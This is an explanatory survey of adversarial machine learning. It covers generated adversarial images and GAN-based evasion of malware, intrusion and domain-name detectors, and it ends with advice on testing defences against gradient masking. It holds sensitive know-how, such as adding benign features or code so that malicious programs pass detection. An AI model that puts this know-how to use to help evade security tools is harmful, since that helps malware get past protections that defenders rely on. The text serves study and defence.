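Attacks on individual images have improved since. One called GRA, also in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% of images and four transformers on 46.3% to 72.9%. Nakka and Alahi's best generator averaged only 25.0% on transformers, but GRA had a perturbation budget of 16 instead of 10, and the surrogate and targets also differed. Wang and colleagues found that some published attacks fail to beat established baselines when all of them run under the same settings, so we cannot tell from these figures which approach transfers better. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) combines the two approaches by optimising each input separately over the latent codes of a pretrained generative model instead of over pixels.

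## How are adversarial inputs generated without a small-change limit?

With a perturbation budget, an attacker doesn't have to check the true class of an altered image, because an image that stays close enough to a photograph labelled as a robin presumably still shows a robin. An attacker who generates whole images has no original to stay close to, and so needs another way to establish the true class.

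Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the example of a stop sign. An attacker limited to small changes can put stickers on an existing sign. Without the limit, the attacker can manufacture a new sign in another size or font, and drivers will still recognise it. They define an *unrestricted adversarial example* as any realistic image x for which

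o(x) ≠ f(x),

where f(x) is the classifier's answer and o(x) is the label that a person would give. Adversarial examples within a budget also meet this definition, so the attacker loses no options by dropping the budget. But o(x) now has to come from people.

Without a small-change limit, an attack on a linear classifier can move an input so far that its true class changes too. Suppose that human judgement also followed a flat boundary, v·x + c = 0, at a slight angle to the classifier's boundary, w·x + b = 0. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then all the inputs for which the two scores have opposite signs, and they fill the wedges between the boundaries. An attacker who starts where both scores are positive and moves the input against w will usually cross both boundaries. The classifier is wrong between the two crossings, but right again beyond the second, where the input really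 belongs to the other class. A small limit on the size of the change keeps the attacker from going that far. Without one, the attack needs another way to stop before the second crossing.

### Searching near an input's latent code

The earliest of the three approaches still starts from an existing input, but measures closeness between latent codes instead of pixels. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN generator G on unlabelled data. A GAN has no encoder, so they added an *inverter* I, a network that estimates the code of a given input. Its training reduces two errors, one in rebuilding real inputs as G(I(x)) and one in recovering the codes of generated inputs. The adversarial example for x is then G(z*), where

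z* = the code z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

To find an adversarial version of an image x, the attacker draws 5,000 random codes within a small radius of I(x), the image's own code, generates an image from each and submits the images to the classifier. If none of them changes the predicted label, the attacker widens the radius by 0.01 and tries again. A faster version starts with a wide radius and narrows it. Both methods need only the predicted labels, so they also work on a random forest, which has no gradient. The resulting changes look like differences in handwriting, such as a thicker stroke, rather than scattered specks.

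If both the classifier and the generator are linear, no search is necessary. With G(z) = Az + d, the score is (Aᵀw)·z plus a constant, so it is linear in the code z, and the shortest latent distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the current score divided by ‖Aᵀw‖₂. The vector Aᵀw depends only on the part of w that the generator can produce in its images. If w is a fine pixel pattern that the generator cannot produce, Aᵀw is close to zero and no nearby code changes the classifier's answer, even if a tiny signed change to every pixel would. Failing to find a natural adversarial example is therefore weak evidence that the classifier resists PGD.

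Zhao and colleagues tested two MNIST classifiers, a random forest of five trees with 90.5% clean accuracy and LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 98.7%. Their search runs until the classifier's prediction changes, so they report the latent distance instead of a success rate. The distance averaged 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet over 100 test digits. Among 80 classifiers in a further test, the more accurate ones generally required larger distances, and they suggest using the distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. They did not test an adversarially trained classifier.

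They checked the images with human participants in a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question. Participants judged that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, and 71% of those made against LeNet. They also said which of the two images was closer to the original, but nobody asked them which digit they saw, so a 5 changed into a convincing 3 would have passed the check.

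Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can move an image into another class, and that they saw this happen. In one of their experiments, the search changed a building classifier's output from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and, in one case, turning a tree into a tower. If the changed image shows a tower, the new label may be correct. The link between accuracy and distance is ambiguous for the same reason, since an accurate classifier's output may change only once the search has drawn a different digit.

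The method also works on sentences, where adding small numerical noise is impossible. One test used classifiers that label a second sentence as implied by a first, contradicted by it or neither. The first sentence described a man grilling, and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicted it. When the search changed the second sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the simplest classifier labelled it as implied by the first. This label is plainly wrong, but a person had to read the new sentence to confirm that.

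### Searching a class-conditional GAN

Song and colleagues start from a class instead of an existing image. They use an AC-GAN, whose generator g(z, y) takes a latent code z and the class y that the image should show. An auxiliary classifier c, trained together with the generator, predicts the class of real and generated images. The attacker chooses the class y that people should see and the wrong answer t that the target f should give, draws a random starting code z⁰, and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise

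L = −log f(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y)).

Here f(t | ·) and c(y | ·) are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to t and y, m is the length of the code, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term rewards the wrong answer. The second penalises each entry of the code only for moving by more than r, because otherwise every search might end at the same image. The third keeps the image in class y according to the auxiliary classifier, which plays the role of the human boundary v·x + c = 0 in the linear example. This works only where the auxiliary classifier does not share the target's mistakes. The method leaves the generator fixed and runs a new search for each image, whereas AdvGAN trains its generator to attack.

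Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each image to check its true class. They could also mark an image as belonging to no class or not looking legitimate. The majority vote was taken as the true class. On ordinary MNIST digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a given budget can cause errors on more than a certain share of images. For a budget of 0.1, that share was 35.0% for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit for each classifier, all of which it misclassified. The workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. The proofs still hold, because they cover only small changes to given images. Of the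 images meant to show a 1, the workers confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of the supposed errors on that digit were invalid.

The same attack also worked against adversarially trained classifiers. Song and colleagues generated 100 images for each pair of intended class and target answer, and counted a success only if the workers accepted the intended class. The attack succeeded on 85.2% of images against the MNIST network from Mądry's group, 84.2% against a network for house numbers and 91.1% against one that classifies faces as female or male. Attacks limited to small changes to real test images succeeded on 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5%, even though any error counted as a success. The difference suggests that adversarial training had moved the boundary away from existing images without correcting it for new images of the same classes.

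When the researchers tested other classifiers on the accepted MNIST images, an ordinarily trained network of the same design classified 95.1% correctly, and a hardened ResNet 93.7%. These networks' labels mostly matched the workers', which makes it more likely that the target's errors were real but also means that the attack transfers poorly. Adding a trainable pattern of up to 0.3 per pixel to the generated image improved transfer, lowering these accuracies to 78.3% and 84.9%.

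An image can have a clear class and still look artificial. In another test, workers saw a generated image next to a real one and had to pick the generated one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the attacks on the two certified classifiers. For PGD images made with a perturbation budget large enough to reach a similar attack success rate, they were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

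Instead of searching, Yu and colleagues further trained an ordinary conditional GAN to produce images that the target misclassifies, returning to ordinary training at intervals so that the images would keep their class. On pictures of clothes, this worked for classes with similar outlines, such as pullovers and coats, but poorly for trousers and sneakers. However, images can also drift most easily from one class to another when the classes are similar, and the researchers give no count of how people labelled the results.

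### Steering a diffusion model

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) argue in *AdvDiff* that GANs are poorly suited to this kind of attack. A GAN's latent code is short, so a small change to it can alter the image's whole content, often turning it into the class that the attacker wants the classifier to report. With a diffusion model, the attacker can spread the change across many denoising steps.

AdvDiff uses an existing diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class y. To make the target f answer a instead, it splits each denoising step in two:

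x_{t−1} = μ(x_t, y) + σ_t n,

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + s σ_t² ∇ log f(a | x_{t−1}).

In the first line, which is the ordinary denoising step, the diffusion model computes μ, the expected image at the next lower noise level, and adds fresh Gaussian noise n of strength σ_t. The second line moves the result in the direction that most increases the target's probability for a, with s setting the strength of the move. The next denoising step starts from x*_{t−1}.

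The second line follows from Bayes' rule. The attacker wants to sample from the ordinary distribution of the next image, multiplied by f(a | x), so that images the target assigns to a become more likely. The logarithm of the ordinary distribution is −‖x − μ‖² / (2σ_t²) plus a constant. Close to μ, log f(a | x) is approximately a constant plus h·(x − μ), where h is its gradient. Adding the two and completing the square gives

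−‖x − μ − σ_t² h‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant,

which is the same Gaussian with its centre shifted by σ_t² h. In practice, AdvDiff evaluates the gradient at the sampled image x_{t−1} rather than at μ, and scales it by s.

For logistic regression, the size of this push follows from the gradient of the log-probability of the wrong class, which is −(1 − p)w, where p is that class's current probability. For the classifier from the first section, with 784 weights of ±0.05 and a score of 3, setting σ_t = 0.1 and s = 1 moves each pixel by 0.1² × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005, far less than the added noise of 0.1. This lowers the score by about 0.019. The pushes weaken as p rises, but about 200 of them would bring the score to zero if nothing else changed it. AdvDiff uses 200 steps on ImageNet and 500 on MNIST.

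Denoising can remove the attack's pushes along with the noise. Dai and colleagues say that earlier diffusion attacks therefore needed larger pushes, which reduced image quality. The target classifier also cannot classify very noisy images, so guidance has little effect in the early steps. AdvDiff therefore also computes the target's gradient at the finished image, adds it to the starting noise and generates the image again. In the experiments, it ran this cycle 10 times on MNIST and 5 times on ImageNet.

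Two other attacks from 2023 use diffusion differently. AdvDiffuser adds an adversarial perturbation at every denoising step, which requires an extra gradient step each time, as *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) explains. DiffAttack, by Chen and colleagues, starts from an existing image and optimises its latent representation inside a diffusion model, using the model's attention maps to preserve the layout. (Kang and colleagues gave the same name to a separate attack on diffusion-based cleaning.)

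Dai and colleagues tested these attacks on ImageNet classes against an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on PGD examples. The comparison included AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that limit the size of the change, here to 8 out of 255.

| Attack | Success, ordinary ResNet-50 | Success, PGD-trained ResNet-50 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 56.2% | 0.5 |
| GAN search after Song and colleagues | 96.8% | 81.5% | 11.2 |
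| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 90.6% | 38.6 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 88.4% | 28.2 |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8% | 92.4% | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 94.5% | 9.6 |

Dai and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and had to reimplement AdvDiffuser, so differences of a few points between the diffusion attacks mean little. The comparison also omits results for generated images without any attack. A hardened network misclassifies some of those too, and these errors are counted as successes for the attack. These errors cannot explain the whole result, because AutoAttack also started from generated images and reached only 56.2%.

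On MNIST, AdvDiff succeeded on 88.6% of images against a PGD-trained LeNet and 86.5% against a PGD-trained ResNet-18, while PGD succeeded on 25.6% and 20.8%. Training a ResNet-18 on 1,000 AdvDiff images per digit raised its accuracy under AdvDiff from 7.9% to about a third, compared with 13.5% after training on PGD examples. However, the AdvDiff-trained network classified only 16.8% of images correctly under PGD. Dai and colleagues attribute the limited gain to AdvDiff's endless random starting points, each of which can lead to a new adversarial image.

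Later attacks mostly refine the guidance. *ScoreAdv* (2025) also samples an ordinary denoising step first and then adds a change based on the target's gradient, and *NatADiff* (2025) is another guided diffusion attack. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) covers adversarially trained networks and several methods that clean the input first, and concludes that defences designed for norm-limited changes remain ineffective against unrestricted attacks. *Deceptive Diffusion* instead trains a new diffusion model on images that already contain adversarial changes. Ordinary sampling from that model produces adversarial images roughly in proportion to their share of the training data. Someone who can tamper with the training set of another person's image generator could therefore make it produce adversarial images.

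### When the classifier's "error" is correct

All of these success rates depend on whether the generated images still show the intended class. If the generator produces a 9 instead of the intended 4, a classifier that outputs 9 is correct. The usual success rate, which Guo and colleagues define as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total, counts every misclassification without checking the image's true class.

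An attack's success rate depends on what counts as a success and what the researchers divide by. Suppose an attacker generates 1,000 images and the classifier gives an answer other than the intended class on 800 of them. The reported success rate is 80%. If people then look at those 800 images and reject the intended label on 200, 600 successes remain and the rate falls to 60%. Dividing by the 800 misclassified images instead, as Song and colleagues did for the certified classifiers, gives 75%.

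The effect of wrongly drawn images can be much larger, because the search selects for them. A classifier that always agreed with people would have no adversarial examples, but a search that continued until the answer differed from the intended class would eventually find an image that the generator drew wrongly. The attack would then have a success rate of 100% without finding a single real error. The share of such images could grow as the target classifier improves. Song and colleagues argue that a disagreement between classifier and generator is more likely to be the classifier's mistake, but their proof needs strong assumptions. Their human labels are better evidence. Workers accepted slightly more images for the classifier with the stronger certificate, so at least in that comparison, a more robust target did not lead to more wrongly drawn images.

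The AdvDiff paper checks whether generated MNIST images keep their intended class, but does not correct its success rates for those that don't. Twenty participants looked for images whose class had changed, and flagged 102 of 1,000 from AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 from the GAN search. If the same proportions hold for the successful attacks on the PGD-trained LeNet, AdvDiff's success rate falls from 88.6% to about 80%, and the GAN search's from 79.4% to about 46%. This rough correction widens AdvDiff's lead from 9 to 34 percentage points.

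Song and colleagues' workers, by contrast, rejected only 11% to 13% of the images made against the certified classifiers. The two studies used different targets and search settings. They also gave people different tasks, as people chose a digit in one and looked for changed digits in the other. A rate of label drift therefore applies only to the experiment that measured it, and using it to correct another study's results would be unsafe.

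For ImageNet, Dai and colleagues relied on automatic measures of image quality. One of these was precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones. Precision was 0.94 for the diffusion model without an attack, 0.90 for AdvDiff and 0.85 for AdvDiff's untargeted version. But a clear picture of the wrong class also resembles real images, so high precision does not show that the images still depict the intended class. The untargeted version most needs a check by people, because it directly lowers the target classifier's probability for the intended class and can do so by making the object less recognisable.

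Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested several attacks independently. Their definition requires that people give the altered image the same label as the original. They excluded photographs that the target already misclassified, since an attacker could "succeed" on those by changing nothing, and photographs with several labelled objects, because naming the second object isn't an error. On the remaining 2,966 ImageNet photographs, DiffAttack succeeded on 45.2% against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 88.4% in Dai and colleagues' test. The two tests used different hardened networks, so stricter selection of images may explain only part of the gap.

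The same test included two other diffusion attacks. ACA, which searches a diffusion model's latent space, succeeded on 42.8% of the photographs. AdvPP, which balances making the target misclassify the image against keeping it similar to the original by a learned measure, succeeded on 8.1%. An older attack that recolours parts of the photograph succeeded on 92.2%.

Fazlija and colleagues then had 346 people rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the attack they appeared alongside. DiffAttack's images averaged −1.39, ACA's −1.16 and AdvPP's −0.52. None of the six attacks came within 0.2 points of the real photographs, the margin the researchers had set for calling an attack imperceptible. Automatic measures, taken together, ranked the recolouring attack first, but people rated its images the most obviously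 modified.

The participants judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. This would hardly matter for an attack within a small budget, but ACA's images resemble the originals only vaguely and often show the main object in an abstract form, so some may no longer belong to the original class. Without human labels, it is unclear how many of ACA's successes were real errors.

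## Do generated attacks fool malware and intrusion detectors?

People have to confirm the true class of a generated image, whereas altered malware has to be checked to see whether it still runs and does harm. If the changes break the program, the attacker gains nothing by evading the detector.

Detectors of malware and network attacks often use yes/no features, such as whether a program calls a certain system function, or counts, such as the number of failed logins. An attacker cannot change a yes/no feature by a fraction such as the 0.077 in the earlier image example, so it makes more sense to measure an attack by the number of features it changes. Removing a feature can also break the program. For example, a program that has to write files will fail without the call that writes them. Adding a call usually doesn't break anything, so many attacks only add features.

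Several common detectors also give the attacker no gradient to follow. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of threshold tests, and a random forest combines the votes of many trees. A small change that crosses no threshold does not affect the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Against a linear detector, the best add-only attack still has an exact solution. Let a positive score mean malware. Adding an absent feature i changes the score by wᵢ, so only absent features with negative weights help the attacker. The lowest score within reach is

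b + (sum of wᵢ over the features present) + (sum of the negative wᵢ over the features absent),

and the program can evade detection if and only if this number is negative. To add as few features as possible, the attacker starts with the most negative weight. If a program has a score of 3 and the helpful features have weights of −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.5 and −0.4, the first four lower the score to 0.1 and the fifth lowers it to −0.3. Lowd and Meek's "good word" attacks, which Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list among the field's early works, apply the same idea to spam filters by padding a message with words typical of legitimate mail.

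### MalGAN

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, designed MalGAN for an attacker who knows which features a detector uses and can see its answers, but knows nothing else about it. They described each program by 160 yes/no features, one for each system function that it might call. The generator receives this list, m, together with ten random numbers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. Rounding these outputs gives a list o′ of features to add, and the adversarial example is

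m′ = m OR o′,

so every feature that was present stays present. Rounding would block the gradient, so during training the larger of mᵢ and the unrounded output takes its place. The gradient itself comes from a surrogate that copies the detector's labels and keeps learning alongside the generator, as in AdvGAN's dynamic distillation.

Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and attacked six detectors. They trained MalGAN and the detector on the same programs in one setting and on separate programs in the other. The table gives the share of test malware each detector caught.

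| Detector | Same data, before | Same data, after | Separate data, before | Separate data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
| Vote of all five | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

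Hu and Tan attribute the small remaining detection rate of the random forest and the decision tree to their structure, which is harder for a neural surrogate to imitate. For logistic regression, the formula above explains the result more simply. MalGAN's loss does not penalise additions, so the best output for every program is the same list of all features with negative weights. Detection fell to zero because these benign features together outweighed the malicious ones in nearly every test program. Anyone who knew the weights could have found this weakness by adding them up, without a GAN.

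The surrogate's continual updating matters more for the random forest. Hu and Tan also tried a method by Grosse and colleagues that adds one feature at a time, following the gradient of a surrogate trained only on unaltered programs. The forest caught 90.96% of the test malware. Retraining the surrogate on the altered programs reduced detection to 46.18% on the training set, but only to 90.12% on the test set. Hu and Tan do not report how many features MalGAN added, or how often the detectors raised false alarms on benign programs.

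### Network traffic and domain names

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) applied a similar scheme to intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. It used the NSL-KDD benchmark, which describes each connection by 41 features. The generator leaves the *functional* features alone, which are those an attack needs in order to work. For denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a server, these are the connection's basic properties and the traffic statistics for the last two seconds. The generator can change the features that describe the connection's content and the statistics over the last 100 connections. In a second test, Lin and colleagues also fixed 12 of these changeable features.

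| Detector | Denial-of-service attacks detected, original | Only functional features fixed | 12 more features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.37% | 0.04% | 25.66% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.94% | 0.00% | 0.62% |
| Neural network | 82.70% | 1.56% | 48.44% |
| Logistic regression | 79.85% | 1.23% | 34.00% |
| Decision tree | 75.13% | 0.38% | 10.49% |
| Random forest | 73.28% | 1.32% | 25.98% |
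| Nearest neighbours | 77.22% | 0.92% | 70.97% |

The result thus depends heavily on which features the attacker can control. Statistics over the last 100 connections also depend on other traffic, and the generator can combine values that no real traffic would produce. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not implement the attack on raw traffic. They also tested two kinds of break-in attempt, but the detectors already missed at least 87% of those before any change, so the further drop in detection is weak evidence that the attack works.

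Domain names avoid part of this difficulty because they are only text, so the generator outputs the finished object. Many malware families use a *domain generation algorithm* to find their operator's server. The algorithm produces up to tens of thousands of names a day from a seed that the operator also knows. The defender has to block all of them because the operator needs to register only one.

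Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, trained an autoencoder on popular domain names, then used its decoder as the generator of a GAN and its encoder as the discriminator. They tested the resulting names on a random forest that classifies names by features such as length and the ratio of vowels to consonants. After training on names from DeepDGA and ten existing algorithms, the forest detected 48% of DeepDGA's names and 85% to 100% of those from each of the other algorithms. A forest trained to recognise DeepDGA alone detected about 93% of DeepDGA's names.

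Real detectors can use more than the domain name. Some look for groups of failed look-ups, which an infected machine produces as it works through its list of domains. *DeepDGA* leaves out this context, and *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) criticises a related attack because classifiers that see only characters do not represent those in real use. A GAN may not be necessary, since *CharBot* (2019) presents a much simpler method for evading domain-name classifiers.

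### From a feature list to a working program

To use MalGAN's output, an attacker would have to build a program that has the listed features and still works. Hu and Tan do not report building any. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) name four constraints on attacks in the *problem space*, their term for the set of real objects, such as apps or documents. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. The altered object must behave as before, it must look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes must survive preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. MalGAN's add-only rule addresses these constraints only in part.

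Changes to a real program also rarely affect one feature at a time. A piece of code that contains a wanted feature usually contains others too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call *side-effect features*. If δ is the intended change and η the side effects, the score of a linear detector becomes

w·x + b + w·δ + w·η,

and the attack fails if the last term cancels the gain from the one before it. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. The converse holds if the attacker can change each feature separately, which is seldom possible in software.

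They then built real Android apps to evade DREBIN, a detector that uses a linear SVM on yes/no features. They assumed the attacker knows all the weights, and they used a search instead of a trained generator. Their method copies code from benign apps into a malicious one. The copied code never runs, but it still contributes its features. The method first measures how much each piece of code would change the score, including side effects, and then adds the most helpful pieces until the app passes as benign. This is the greedy attack on a linear detector again, except that it adds pieces of code instead of single features.

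Every app that the tools built evaded detection. Because of software bugs, the tools completed only 89.5% of the apps for the ordinary SVM and 80.4% for Sec-SVM, a hardened version. When the attack aimed for a more confident benign classification, these shares fell to 85% and 73.3%. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which shows that the apps run, but not that every function still works.

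Sec-SVM limits the size of each weight so that the attacker has to change more features. With a limit of 0.2, an app with a score of 3 would need at least 15 added features. Evading Sec-SVM took more features than evading the ordinary SVM, but the finished apps had similar code statistics, presumably because one piece of code can bring in many features. The number of changed features therefore overstated how much harder Sec-SVM was to evade.

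Other attempts to alter real programs were less successful. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier attack on Android apps broke many of them. Another, on Windows programs, preserved their behaviour in a monitored test but left traces that simple checks without machine learning could find. For network traffic, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, cite a study in which altered traffic evaded an intrusion detector up to 35.7% of the time. IDSGAN's rates were more than 98%, although against different detectors. Some later GANs work closer to the real file, such as GAPGAN, which *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes as attacking detectors through a program's bytes instead of a list of its functions.

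### Retraining the detector on generated samples

A detector can quickly learn to recognise a particular generator's output. When Hu and Tan retrained the random forest on MalGAN's examples, it detected all of them. They then retrained MalGAN against the new forest, and the detection rate fell back to 0% within one pass through the training data. The same thing happened in each of ten rounds. The experiment favours the attacker, who can query each new detector as often as needed, but it shows that the forest had learned to detect the old examples while new ones could still evade it.

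Anderson and colleagues tested whether generated samples help a detector catch malware it has never seen. They left out one family of domain names at a time, trained the forest on the other nine with or without DeepDGA's names, and set it to raise false alarms on 1% of legitimate names. The extra names raised detection by four percentage points for three of the harder families, but lowered it by two and three points for two others. The paper reports that average detection rose from 68% to 70%, but its figures for the ten families average about 82% without the extra names and 83% with them, which is a smaller gain.

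*An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) covers 41 phishing URL detectors. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate by only 6% on average.

A *monotonic* classifier can resist add-only attacks without having seen them in training, because adding features can never lower its malware score. In the linear case, this means that no weight is negative. But the classifier can then no longer treat any feature as evidence that a program is benign. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a test on Windows malware in which such classifiers raised many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. They also point out that an attacker could start from a benign app and add a small malicious part to it.

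### Deployed detectors and real attackers

MalGAN, IDSGAN and DeepDGA all attacked classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. Researchers have also defeated detectors in actual use, including the anti-phishing systems of Google and BitDefender, according to *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024). The attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which positions of the input to change, then tried many candidate changes and kept the best. Trying more candidates at each step helped, but with diminishing returns. Real attackers may not compute gradients, but the paper suggests that they could run the same kind of search with random candidates.

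A GAN attack like MalGAN is also hard to carry out in practice because it needs the detector's labels for thousands of generated samples. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe Facebook's spam detection, in which several layers combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the system does not respond immediately, so an attacker would struggle to collect clean labels for a surrogate. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about intrusion detectors, which outsiders are not meant to query, and considers simple blind changes to the traffic a more practical threat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023)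 says that earlier work on practicality ignored how deployed models change over time.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for real cases and found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. A security company then gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which its deep learning detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* later described all 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector, but according to Apruzzese and colleagues, the pages lay close to the decision boundary and went to human experts for review.

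A 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors supports the same conclusion. Entrants had to succeed with as few queries as possible. The first-place team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

None of this proves that attackers never use gradients or generators, and Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot prove it yet. Their sample contains only phishing pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed an attack that pushed a page well past the decision boundary, as the higher-confidence attacks on DREBIN did with apps.

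## How is a defence tested fairly?

A classifier can be protected by processing each image before it is classified, for example by smoothing the image or rebuilding it with a generative model. The easiest way to test this defence is to make adversarial images against the unprotected classifier, process them and count how many the classifier then gets right. This test assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the processing step. A calculation with a linear classifier shows how misleading that assumption can be.

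The classifier in this example again has 784 features, but its pixels form 392 neighbouring pairs. The weights are +0.08 and −0.02 in half of the pairs, and −0.08 and +0.02 in the other half. The 1-norm is 392 × 0.10 = 39.2, so changing each pixel by 0.077 can bring an image with a score of 3 to the boundary, as in the earlier example. The defence replaces both pixels of each pair with their average. If neighbouring pixels in clean images are nearly equal, this leaves the score at about 3.

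An attacker who doesn't know about the averaging lowers one pixel of each pair by ε and raises the other by ε, so the averaging cancels both changes. As long as no pixel hits its limit, the defence looks unbeatable at any budget. An attacker who knows about the averaging moves both pixels in the same direction. Each pair then shifts the score by 0.06ε and all of them together by 23.5ε, so a budget of 3/23.5 ≈ 0.128 reaches the boundary. The defence does help, but it only raises the budget the attacker needs from 0.077 to 0.128, which can't be seen from the first test.

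*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured a similar drop in accuracy on web-shop pages given to AI agents. When the attacker did not know about the defence, accuracy under attack was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. It fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively, when the attacker knew. The confidence intervals are wide, but those for the two kinds of attacker do not overlap.

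### What a threat model must state

A *threat model* sets out the conditions under which a defence is meant to work. Without one, nobody can tell whether a successful attack shows that the defence fails under those conditions or only that it fails outside them.

A fair test depends first on the attacker's goal. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing a defence usually test it against untargeted attacks, because a classifier that withstands these also withstands targeted ones. On ImageNet, however, an untargeted attack can succeed merely by getting one dog breed labelled as another, such as a German shepherd as a Doberman, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks there in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

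The threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues list the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data and any random numbers the defence draws. The attacker normally knows how a randomised defence draws these numbers but not which it will draw. Athalye and colleagues consider a threat model credible only if the attacker knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

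A norm and a value of ε define the budget. For unrestricted adversarial examples or malware, a check of the true class or of the program's behaviour must replace it. The last condition is the number of queries and whether each returns, for example, the full list of scores or only the top class. A company that hosts a classifier can limit queries, but it cannot limit how long an attacker computes on a copy. Athalye and colleagues therefore reject limits on computing effort, such as a cap below several thousand attack steps. A defence that only increases the time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten is no more robust.

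### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A failed attack may not show that a defence is robust, even if the attacker had full knowledge of it. The defence may be *gradient masking*, which means hiding or spoiling the gradients that the attack needs without moving the decision boundary away from the inputs.

Logistic regression can cause a gradient attack to fail by accident. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten leaves the boundary in place but raises a score of 3 to 30. In 32-bit arithmetic, the corresponding probability p rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, so it becomes zero if the program computes it from the rounded value. PGD then does not move the input, even though the boundary is only 0.077 away. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the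 same fault in a published CIFAR-10 network. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero until they divided the scores by a constant, after which PGD gave a much lower robust accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes. A step such as rounding leaves no gradient or a wrong one. Random choices make the gradient differ from run to run. And when a defence repeats a computation many times, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit on its way back through all the repetitions. They also list five signs that a tester can look for:

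- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one, which has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack without any budget still fails on some inputs. It should always succeed, since it could turn the input into anything.
- Random search within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
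- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The defence thermometer encoding showed the second sign. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their white-box attack at ε = 0.031. But images made against a different hardened network, without access to the defended one, lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%.

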